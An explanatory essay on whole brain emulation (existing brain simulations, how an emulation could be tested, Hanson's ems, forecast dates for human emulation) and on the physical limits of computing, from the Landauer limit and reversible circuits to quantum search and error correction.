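The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about a cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain. Surgeons removed the tissue during epilepsy surgery. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and the researchers had fully checked 104 cells when they published the map in 2024.

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, or nearly as many, are mainly tests of computers. One Japanese team simulated a human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on the K computer, 578 times slower than real time. The team connected the neurons at random, using probabilities from anatomical studies. The model reproduced a reflex that steadies the eyes when the scene moves. The Digital Twin Brain, a Chinese project, simulated 86 billion neurons, using large-scale brain scans to decide which areas should connect. It has 47.8 trillion synapses, whereas the human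 neocortex alone has about 164 trillion.

| Simulation | Neurons | How the builders chose the connections |
|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 | Wiring maps, then tuning to match recordings |
| Fly model by Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 | Map of one fly's brain |
| Blue Brain's rat cortex | 4.2 million | Closeness of branches, adjusted to match average densities |
| Japanese human cerebellum | 68 billion | Random draws based on anatomy |
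| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | Brain scans that can't show single neurons |

The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor measure of how closely it matches a brain, because anyone with enough computing power can add more. A programmer can copy the same simple neuron 86 billion times and connect the copies at random. The result will have as many neurons as a human brain but contain no information about a real one. Neurons also differ in what they contribute. About 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum, yet a few people born without a cerebellum have learned to walk and talk, though with difficulty.

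Copying a brain's real wiring isn't enough to make a simulation match it. BAAIWorm's neurons are much more realistic than the fly model's, but experiments have confirmed more of the fly model's predictions. This is partly because Shiu and colleagues could test single neurons in living flies, which is far harder in mice and almost impossible in people.

### Models trained to predict brain activity

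Many research groups now train neural networks to predict recordings of brain activity instead of building a brain model from its parts. They hope that more data will keep improving the networks, as happened with language models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or started building such models this year, and that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach.

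Stanford's version is meant to be a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, which is a huge amount for this kind of research. But the scanners measure blood flow in the brain and magnetic fields outside the head. If one measurement covers a cubic millimetre of cortex, it combines the activity of about 16,000 neurons. A model trained on such data might predict how a person's visual cortex will respond to a photograph, but researchers could not use the data to find out which neurons connect or where the person stores a memory.

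Predictive models can be very accurate. In 2025 Eric Wang and others trained one on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. It predicted how neurons would respond to new videos, and its simulated neurons responded most strongly to much the same positions and angles as the real ones. After training on eight mice, it could also adapt to new animals. But only the model's outputs correspond to real neurons. Training set its internal connections to make the predictions accurate, and they have no particular relation to the mouse's synapses.

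A model that predicts normal brain activity well can still fail as an emulation when something changes. Similarly, someone with years of traffic counts could predict a town's rush hour very well without a street map, but would struggle to predict traffic after a bridge closed. One zebrafish model predicts the next frames in a three-dimensional video of the brain. It doesn't represent individual neurons, so a researcher can't use it to find out what would happen if one of them died. Its longer-range predictions were also worse when the fish was in a situation missing from the training data.

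Neuroscientists disagree about how much predictive models can explain. Mineault and Bing Brunton debated this in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, as well as whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body. The models could still help with emulation, for instance by using neurons' shape and chemistry to estimate how they behave.

### How could we tell that an emulation had worked?

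Zanichelli and colleagues propose minimum ingredients for an emulation, including an accurate wiring map, several cell types, neurons with more than one compartment, interacting chemical signals, and connections that can grow and disappear. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons. No existing model meets all these conditions. A model with every ingredient could still behave wrongly, so researchers would need to compare its behavior with the animal's.

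A good first test is to silence or activate a neuron in the animal, do the same in the model, and compare the effects on the rest of the brain. For the worm, researchers could tune a model on half of Randi's 23,433 measurements and see how well it predicts the other half. A model that had only learned to imitate normal activity would probably do badly. Because brains are noisy, the model only needs to predict a recording of the worm about as well as another recording would.

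The emulation should also stay active when nothing is happening. No one has yet simulated a whole fly brain in which every neuron fires at its natural resting rate. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a living one, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. The check would be useful but not decisive, because a simple model much like Shiu's has already reproduced the compass.

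Learning is a stricter test of an emulation. Flies remember the outcomes of fights, and males remember being rejected by a female. Researchers could give the emulation and a group of living flies the same experiences, then compare how quickly they learn, how long they remember and how else their behaviour changes. The test would have to run for hours or days of simulated time, which would also reveal errors in the plasticity rules whose effects build up slowly.

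The most convincing test of an emulation would be to match it to the individual animal it was copied from. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right. Researchers could record the habits of ten flies, scan their brains and ask a second team to match the unlabelled emulations to the flies by their habits. The chance of matching all ten by luck would be about 1 in 3.6 million. A generic emulation would only need habits within the normal range for flies.

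These tests need controls that ought to fail, such as the same model with shuffled wiring or a short script with a few rules. If the script does as well as the emulation, the test is too easy. Eon's video would have failed for this reason. The body should not do the brain's work either, so a digital fly should move its legs through a simulated nerve cord. Earlier maps covered the nerve cord separately, but the 2026 maps show how it connects to the brain in the same fly.

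The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish to be possible in three to eight years. The zebrafish may be the better candidate for testing whether an emulation matches the individual animal it copies, because modellers still lack whole-brain activity recordings from the flies whose brains were mapped. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset of both activity and structure in a single zebrafish brain.

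## Would an emulated brain be superintelligent, and could it come before other AI?

Even a perfect emulation would only be as intelligent as the person it copied. In 2010 David Chalmers asked whether emulation is an "extendible" method, meaning one that engineers can keep improving to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning seems to be extendible, but emulation isn't obviously so, since a better scan only makes the copy more accurate. Chalmers thought emulations could still lead beyond human intelligence if engineers ran them faster, had many of them work together or modified them. Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is an emulation running on very fast hardware.

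Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes such a future in the most detail. He imagines companies training an emulation, or "em", for a job and copying it a million times, until the world economy doubles every few weeks. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he expects a typical em to run 1,000 times as fast as a human, and most ems to be copies of the best few hundred people. The easiest improvement is to choose the originals well. A thousand copies of an outstanding physicist could be a stronger team than any existing department, although they would all start with the same blind spots.

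### Speed or copies?

Suppose a project has a million H100s, about 2% of the world's stock, and each emulation needs 20,000 of them to run at human speed. If an emulation's speed is proportional to the number of chips it runs on, the project can run many slow emulations or a few fast ones.

| Use of the chips | Ten years of thinking that one mind must do in order | 500 separate tasks of one year each |
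|---|---|---|
| 50 emulations at human speed | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 emulations at 5 times human speed | 2 years | 10 years |
| 1 emulation at 50 times human speed | 10 weeks | 10 years |

In this idealised case, extra speed is never worse than extra copies, and much better for work that can't be divided into parts. But the single fast emulation would live through 500 subjective years in a decade. Hanson expects an em's useful career to last perhaps a subjective century, or two years at that speed. The project could restart the emulation from an earlier saved state, but the emulation would lose everything it had learned since.

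Hardware would also limit an emulation's speed. A moderately detailed brain model advances in steps of a ten-thousandth of a second, and the chips running it have to exchange signals at each step. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds per step. At 100 times human speed, they have one microsecond, roughly the time a message takes to cross a large computer's network. At Hanson's 1,000 times, they have a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. Signals between real neurons often take a millisecond or so to arrive, so a design that exchanged messages less often could perhaps run ten times faster. Still, the largest human-scale simulation so far ran at least 65 times slower than real time, so a few times human speed would be a good result for an early emulation.

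An emulation would also be very expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, about 200 times what a senior professional costs. If the price fell by 30% a year, an emulation would cost as little as the professional after about 15 years. The comparison with frontier AI models is much less favorable. If a model needs 8 to 16 chips, the hardware for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of it. All the AI chips in the world could run only about 2,500 emulations at human speed, which is fewer than the number of people a large university employs.

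### Could emulations improve themselves?

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this online in 2008. Their collected exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), includes an argument by Carl Shulman for rapid self-improvement. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, a project can use emulated engineers to make emulations cheaper, then spend the savings on more engineers, who find more savings.

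Shulman expressed this as a simple equation. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent improving the software, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then *s* grows at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* depends on *s* because past research makes emulations more efficient.

The outcome depends on how quickly research becomes harder. If doubling *s* also doubles *e*, the emulated workforce keeps doubling at regular intervals. If it raises *e* by only 50%, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it triples *e*, each doubling takes less time and growth explodes. Shulman expected ten times as much hardware to set off an explosion, but in this equation extra hardware changes only the pace. Nobody knows which case would apply to emulations, and in all of them efficiency must eventually reach a limit.

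Hanson expected that engineers could fairly easily make the first emulations several orders of magnitude more efficient, because the first versions would include far more detail than necessary. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without understanding how the brain works. He added that a method that could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also make them smarter.

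Memory requirements give some support to Yudkowsky's doubt. Even if each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses took up only one byte, the model would fill about 2,100 H100s, roughly a tenth of the 20,000 in the example above. To shrink the model much further, engineers would have to leave out synapses or replace whole circuits with something simpler, which would require knowing what the circuits do. Cheaper memory would help without that knowledge, but that is an improvement in hardware.

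Emulations would be much easier to experiment on than living brains. Engineers could record every neuron, change one thing, and restore a saved copy if the change did harm. They might add neurons, adjust the simulated chemistry or connect the brain directly to other software. But useful changes are probably hard to find by luck, since many drugs alter mood, memory or personality and none has made anyone dramatically more intelligent. Testing would also be slow, and at $40,000 an hour, running 100 altered copies for a month each would cost about $3 billion. Hanson assumes in his book that ems will remain recognisably human, with only limited changes to their minds.

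Running emulations faster and copying them could therefore produce a speed or collective superintelligence once hardware is cheap enough. A quality superintelligence would need discoveries beyond emulation itself. Emulated researchers could look for these, but they might well find them through ordinary AI research rather than by editing their own brains.

### When could a human emulation arrive?

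Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing random values for the main uncertainties:

- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons;
- the budget for computing, from $1 million to $1 billion;
- the future price of computing, from curves fitted to past data that eventually level off;
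- the date when serious work on brain-scale scanning starts, at some point in the following 30 years;
- the time that scanning and neuroscience then take, with an average of about 10 years for scanning and a much wider spread for neuroscience.

In each future, emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Computers never became good enough in 20% of futures. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, with half of the dates between 2053 and 2080 and only 2.4% before 2040. Emulation therefore arrived by 2064 in only 40% of all futures. With a different set of historical computer prices, the median for successful futures moved to 2059, but computers never became good enough in 51% of futures.

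Sandberg warns that the results largely reflect his own guesses, and some of them now look wrong. Hardware arrived last in 56% of the successful futures, but the main shortage today is biological data. At about $30,000 each, 20,000 H100s cost $600 million, so the richest projects in the model could already afford the hardware for a moderately detailed emulation. But 12 of the 30 years have passed, and nobody has started scanning brains on an industrial scale. If that work starts at a random date between now and 2044 and takes 10 years, it will finish around 2045 on average, and the neuroscience could easily take longer.

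Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, gives similar dates. His optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s. Both depend on first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, so his range for a human emulation extends almost to the end of the century and includes the Metaculus estimate of 2073.

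Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, also wants to emulate a mouse. Doing so before 2030 would be extremely ambitious. According to Schons, a mapping programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure to map a whole one by 2033.

To estimate how much a late arrival would help, Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million could run on the day the first one worked. The answer was one at most when hardware was the last part to arrive, but often hundreds, and in some futures billions, when neuroscience or scanning came last. The objection that emulations would be slow and costly is therefore strong for the next decade or two but much weaker for the 2070s. Progress could also look slow until shortly before the first success, since a missing piece of neuroscience might be discovered suddenly.

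### The case for earlier dates

Automated proofreading has already lowered estimates of the time and money needed to map a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the work would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that better software, neuron labels and expansion microscopy could cut this to about five years and $100 million. Most of the saving would come from proofreading, which made up more than 95% of the old cost estimate.

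Much larger funding could also speed up brain emulation. One per cent of this year's spending on AI chips and data centres would be around $10 billion, more than twice the price of the cheapest proposed set of microscopes for scanning a human brain. With that much money, laboratories could work on many animals and try several methods at once.

Nobody has committed such sums, though, and investors have little reason to do so when ordinary AI earns money much sooner. Extra spending would also do less to speed up steps that have to happen in order. Engineers need good models of small brains before they know what to measure in a mouse, and they would want a working mouse emulation before destroying a human brain to scan it.

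### Would ordinary AI come first?

On these dates, emulation is very unlikely to come before other human-level AI. The updated version of Cotra's model puts human-level AI at around 2030, nearly 20 years before Schons's optimistic date for an emulation. Even if human-level AI took until the early 2040s, it would probably still come first.

An older argument from neuroscience supports the same conclusion. Long before researchers can copy a whole brain, they will understand some of its parts, and AI developers could borrow the useful ones. A complete emulation requires knowing the rules by which synapses change, and these would be especially useful to AI developers because they are in effect the brain's learning algorithm. Bostrom and others therefore worried that a push for emulation would produce brain-inspired AI instead.

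Brain-inspired AI could arrive before brain emulation, and neuroscience has contributed to AI in the past. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and the networks that transformed image recognition drew on studies of the visual cortex. But most recent advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, owe little to neuroscience. AI has also contributed ideas to neuroscience. Richard Sutton published an important method of learning from rewards in 1988, nearly a decade before neuroscientists showed that dopamine signals in the brain follow a similar pattern.

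### Hanson's case for emulation

Hanson thought ordinary AI would be slow to arrive. In his talk *The Age of Em*, he says he asked veteran AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, so at a steady pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in all. Emulation could then come first even if it took a century. But this estimate assumes that progress stays steady and that each field has to advance separately. Large neural networks broke both assumptions by improving quickly at many tasks at once.

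*The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor's review of the book, had already identified a related weakness. Hanson's scenario requires human-level intelligence to be so complicated that people can't understand it well enough to build it from scratch soon after emulations appear. Today's developers get around this problem by training very capable models without understanding in detail how they work.

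Hanson makes a different argument in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He points out that human minds are stuck on biological hardware while computers keep improving. Emulations would remove that disadvantage by running on the same chips as other software, and they might take back jobs that people had lost to computers. He also expects human minds to stay better at some tasks for a long time, because evolution integrated their abilities unusually well, and he thinks it very unlikely that one team will suddenly invent a general AI. He had put the chance that his book *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide to the future at 5% or more, and these considerations led him to raise it to 80%.

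This is mainly an argument that ems would find work whenever they arrived, whether or not they came first. Its weakness is that even if ems can use the same chips as learned models, an em that needs a thousand times as many has to be vastly better at something to be worth running. Hanson is right that AI has advanced through many improvements at several companies, but those improvements have added up to general systems very quickly.

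In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, an article from the time of GPT-3, Hanson guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. He also bet on the question with the researcher Matthew Barnett. In October 2024, 71 forecasters on the bet's Metaculus page, Barnett's *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. Hanson has not dropped the scenario, and gave a talk on it, *The Age of EM* (2026), at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. But his odds from the GPT-3 period are poor evidence of what he thinks now, after several years of rapid progress in language models.

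### How advanced AI could make emulation possible

AI systems may build the first human emulation. They could take over tracing and proofreading, choose the most informative experiments and fit the equations to the results. They might also replace some laboratory work with detailed simulations of synapses. With current methods, simulating the chemistry of one synapse for long enough to study learning could cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a measurement on a real neuron. Better algorithms could make the simulation much cheaper, while the cost of the measurement depends mostly on physical supplies and microscope time.

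Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process much, because a lot of it is handling biological tissue. Expansion microscopy would require cutting a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. Each block needs four or five days of soaking, setting, swelling, staining and imaging, including about an hour and a half of hands-on work. The hands-on work adds up to 1.8 million hours, or around 1,000 people working for a year. Robots could replace the people, but someone would have to build them, along with thousands of microscopes.

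Other delays come from biology, such as the months that neurons grown in a dish need to mature. Researchers would also have to test the process on mice, and perhaps monkeys, before trying it on a human brain. Checking that an emulation still remembers and behaves normally after a year of experience takes a year if it runs at human speed, or four months if it runs three times as fast.

If everything worked the first time and the project had about $10 billion, a very capable AI might finish the emulation in six months. More than a year seems more likely, because many steps could fail. Either would be much faster than Schons's dates imply. But this kind of emulation would arrive after human-level AI and would add little to the AI's own progress towards superintelligence.

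Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled for decades, or if governments stopped AI development but allowed brain research to continue. However, a ban on AI might also hinder emulation, because the obvious way to enforce it is to restrict large clusters of AI chips, and emulating even one human brain would require such a cluster.

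## How much faster can computers get under known physics?

Faster computers would help with program search, simulated evolution and brain emulation. Hardware has been improving for decades, but every operation uses energy and releases heat, and chips fail if they get too hot. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have been awkward to cool. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that manufacturers then kept clock speeds between 1 and 6 GHz and put more processors on each chip instead. How much computing the world can do therefore depends increasingly on how much energy each operation takes.

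### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information must release heat. At the smallest scale, information is never lost under the laws of physics, so a complete description of a system's present state would in principle be enough to work out its past. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves the computer with no record of the old value. *Back to the Future* (2018) explains that the information still exists, usually in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat.

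The minimum amount of heat follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy (roughly, disorder) cannot fall:

1. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. After erasure the bit is certainly 0, so its entropy is zero.
3. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least *k* ln 2.
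4. At temperature *T*, that takes *kT* ln 2 of heat.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. According to Markov, an experiment confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012.

Some critics argue that a computer running a fixed program never has two possible earlier states, because its starting point determines every step. Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, replies that a device built to merge two states wastes energy even if only one of them ever occurs. Removing the barrier between the two states lets the device spread into twice as much space, like a gas expanding into an empty container, and pushing it back takes work.

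### Why one FLOP uses so much energy

A FLOP erases many bits because most logic gates lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, roughly 30 of which switch each time.

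An H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule, so each operation takes as much energy as erasing 250 million bits at the Landauer limit. The chip has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch, each operation involves around 15,000 switches, each using roughly 16,000 times the Landauer limit.

Transistors need some of that excess energy to be reliable. If the energy barrier protecting a bit were only as high as the Landauer limit, random heat fluctuations would have about an even chance of pushing the bit over it at each attempt. With a barrier 60 times as high, the chance falls to around one in a billion billion.

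| Operation | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, minimum at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switching one transistor reliably, estimated minimum | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 10 to 350 |
| Switching one logic gate today, low estimate | 10⁻¹⁶ | 35,000 |
| One 16-bit FLOP, arithmetic alone | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP on an H100, whole chip | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 250 million |
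| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. By these figures, fetching a single 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic for one FLOP. AI chips stay efficient by using each number they fetch many times.

### How far can today's transistors go?

Ho and colleagues estimated the greatest possible efficiency of CMOS, the standard technology for making chips. Their formula adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

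energy per FLOP = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

Here *N* is the number of switches per FLOP, and *Q* is the energy per switch. Ho and colleagues assume one wire per switch, with length *L* and capacitance *C* per metre, charged to voltage *V*. In the middle of their ranges, transistors and wires use about the same amount of energy. Lowering the voltage would help most because energy depends on its square, but at very low voltages transistors leak and make errors. They consider 0.1 to 0.6 volts achievable, compared with about 0.7 today. Capacitance is harder to reduce and has stayed almost constant for 15 years.

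One estimate gives a 50% chance that efficiency will stop improving before it reaches 207 times the H100's. That figure is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times. Efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take 21 years. The comparison assumes 16-bit numbers throughout. A developer who could switch to 4-bit numbers without making a model worse would gain up to another factor of 16.

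Recent manufacturing progress looks slower than that. In June 2026 IBM announced a chip process it describes as smaller than one nanometre. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that the process fits nearly twice as many transistors into the same area as IBM's 2021 process, is up to 70% more energy efficient, and could reach the market within five years. If energy efficiency rose by 70% every five years, a 200-fold gain would take 50 years. AI chips should improve faster, since designers can also specialise their circuits.

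A 200-fold gain would be very valuable for ordinary AI but wouldn't make the routes that need the most computation practical. All of today's chips together would need 32 billion years to do the computation that Cotra estimates went into natural evolution, and the gain would cut that to about 150 million years. Electricity would also limit very large training runs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on perfectly optimised 16-bit chips would use about $10,000 of electricity. The electricity for a run a trillion times larger would cost about $10 quadrillion, roughly 90 times gross world product.

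The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, but the energy used for cooling cancels the saving. At −269°C the limit is a seventy-fifth of its room-temperature value, but even an ideal refrigerator uses about 74 joules to remove each joule of heat. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at this temperature and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy. Its developers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips, but refrigeration would reduce that considerably. The device also stores only one bit, and a processor would need billions of devices and the wiring between them.

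### Reversible computing

Ho and colleagues' limit assumes that chips dissipate the energy stored in their circuits every time they switch. A reversible computer would avoid this loss, along with the minimum energy that Landauer's principle requires for erasing a bit, by never erasing information. Its basic component could be the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The gate leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, the gate computes the AND of the other two without erasing them. Applying the gate again restores the third bit to its original value.

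Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be made reversible. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies the final answer into spare memory, and then runs the calculation backwards to blank its working memory. In theory, the heat released per step approaches zero as the machine runs more slowly.

A reversible computer without room for every intermediate result has to remove some by running backwards, then calculate them again later. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) models a calculation as a chain of stages, each computed from the one before. Room to store one more stage doubles the length of chain the computer can complete without erasing anything, but nearly triples the number of steps. With room for 20 stages, it can complete a chain of 524,288 stages, which would take about 1.2 billion steps using Bennett's method,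 or about 2,200 per stage.

The schedule that uses the least energy often includes occasional erasures. In one of Thumann and Soloveichik's examples, the computer has room for four stages, a reversible step uses one unit of energy, and an erasure uses eight. The best schedule advances four stages with nine reversible steps and one erasure, using 17 units. Erasing every old stage immediately would use 36. If an erasure uses no more energy than a reversible step, avoiding erasures saves no energy.

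#### Recovering energy from circuits

Engineers can already build circuits that recover some of their energy. An ordinary chip connects a wire to the full voltage all at once, which wastes energy as heat, and later dumps the stored charge. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and then draws the charge back into the power supply. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, gives the ideal loss as (*RC*/*T*) × *CV*², where *R* is the circuit's resistance, *C* its capacitance, *V* the voltage and *T* the time taken to raise it. Doubling *T* halves the loss, but in real circuits leakage eventually cancels the benefit of running more slowly.

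Adiabatic circuits need reversible logic because a gate that discards its inputs has no path for returning its charge. Such a gate loses the full switching energy, which Thornton puts at about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic could therefore save a lot of energy long before chips approach that limit.

The main drawback of adiabatic circuits is that they are slow. Most designs also need about twice as many devices, and all need a power supply whose voltage rises and falls smoothly without wasting the energy the circuit saves. At 2023 prices, the electricity to run an H100 for five years cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. If an adiabatic equivalent used half the energy per operation but ran at half the speed, a company would have to buy a second $30,000 chip to do the same work, and would save only $1,500 of electricity. This would make sense only if chips became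 much cheaper or electricity much scarcer.

### The ultimate limits

Energy also limits how fast a physical system can change. Under the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible level needs at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) seconds to reach a state clearly distinguishable from its current one. Here *ħ* is a constant from quantum mechanics, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If each operation requires such a change, the system can perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations per second.

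Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Even if a FLOP took 15,000 of these operations, the machine could replay evolution in about a day, by Shulman and Bostrom's highest estimate of the computation needed.

Nobody knows how to build this computer. All its matter would have to turn into energy, so its memory would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. Lloyd calculates that even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the total power output of the Sun.

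For a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd's limit is about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which is still extremely optimistic. At room temperature and the same error rate, erasing the errors in this laptop-sized object would release at least 3 gigawatts of heat, as much as several large power stations produce. Reading its memory one bit at a time would take about 300,000 years, even at a trillion bits per second.

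The limits are open to dispute. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes theoretical systems whose speed can grow without limit relative to their energy. Jordan concludes that a limit on computing speed must rest on assumptions about information density and signal speed as well as energy. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, by contrast, derives bounds from gravity that are a thousand times stricter than Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billion times stricter for serial computing.

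Lloyd notes that some small quantum computers already reach the Margolus-Levitin limit, if we count only the energy of the interactions that carry out each operation. They are still slow because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their atoms, where it contributes nothing to the calculation.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same method to the whole observable universe. Its matter has enough energy for around 10¹⁰² operations per second, and it is a few times 10¹⁷ seconds old, so it could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations in its history. Ignoring gravity, it could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. These figures can rule out some computations, such as a blind search through all programs of 1,000 bits, but they can't show that a computer a trillion times better than today's is feasible.

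Estimates of practical limits can instead be too low. Markov's example is the lasers that print circuits onto chips. Engineers used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres for chip generations down to 14 nanometres, although the usual rule from optics implied that it could not print features as small as 65 nanometres. They did this by distorting the printing patterns to offset the blur. Ho and colleagues' limit could also be too low, though probably not by ten orders of magnitude.

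### What quantum computers can and can't speed up

Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Each possible value has an amplitude, a number that can be negative, and the chance of reading that value is the square of the amplitude's size. Fifty qubits have an amplitude for every string of 50 bits, about 10¹⁵ in all. Quantum computers don't perform ordinary operations faster, but one quantum operation can change all of these amplitudes.

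A quantum computer can hold every possible answer in superposition, but reading its qubits gives only one string, chosen at random with probabilities set by the amplitudes. If it checked every 50-bit password in superposition and then read out a result, it would be no more likely to get the right password than someone who guessed. To do better, an algorithm has to use interference, in which amplitudes with the same sign add up and those with opposite signs cancel, as waves do. The algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel without knowing in advance which answers are wrong.

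Quantum computers can exploit the regular structure of some problems. Peter Shor's algorithm factors large numbers by finding how often a sequence repeats. Amplitudes add up for answers that fit the repetition and cancel for most others, which makes the algorithm exponentially faster than any known ordinary method. Quantum computers should have a similar advantage in simulating molecules and materials. Without such structure, the gains are usually much smaller. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure* (2022) constructs an exception, but notes that researchers have proved that no exponential speedup exists for the most natural unstructured problems.

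#### Grover's search algorithm

Lov Grover's algorithm searches for one correct item among *N* when the only way to recognise it is to test it. All the items start with the same amplitude. In each round, the test flips the sign of the correct item's amplitude, and then the computer reflects every amplitude about the average.

With four items, each amplitude starts at ½. Flipping the sign of the correct item's amplitude makes it −½, and the average becomes ¼. Reflection replaces each amplitude with twice the average minus its old value, so the three wrong ones become 0 and the correct one becomes 1, and a single round finds the answer with certainty. Larger searches take about 0.79 × √*N* rounds, where *N* is the number of items. A search through a million items takes about 785 tests, compared with an average of 500,000 on an ordinary computer.

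No general method of quantum search can be faster than Grover's algorithm. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that the number of steps needed to search *N* possibilities must grow at least as fast as √*N*. Zalka proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that no method gives a better chance of success for the same number of tests, up to the point where Grover's algorithm is almost certain to succeed. Zalka also showed that dividing a search among a million machines makes it a million times faster on ordinary computers but only 1,000 times faster on quantum computers.

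Grover's algorithm can't make a blind search for an intelligent program practical. It cuts the number of tests needed to cover programs of *l* bits from about 2ˡ to about 2^(*l*/2), so the same number of tests covers programs up to twice as long. At 10¹⁵ operations per test, all the world's AI chips could cover programs of up to about 50 bits in a year. Quantum machines of the same speed could reach about 100 bits if they could somehow run as a single processor, but only about 77 bits, or fewer than ten characters of text, if they ran as 50 million separate machines.

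#### The cost of error correction

Real quantum computers are also much slower than ordinary ones, because qubits make frequent errors and correcting them takes time. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that an error-corrected Toffoli gate would take about 170 microseconds on a superconducting machine. At that speed, a test requiring 10¹⁵ such gates in sequence would take about 5,400 years. Producing gates in parallel could make the machine 10 to 100 times faster, but would need many more qubits.

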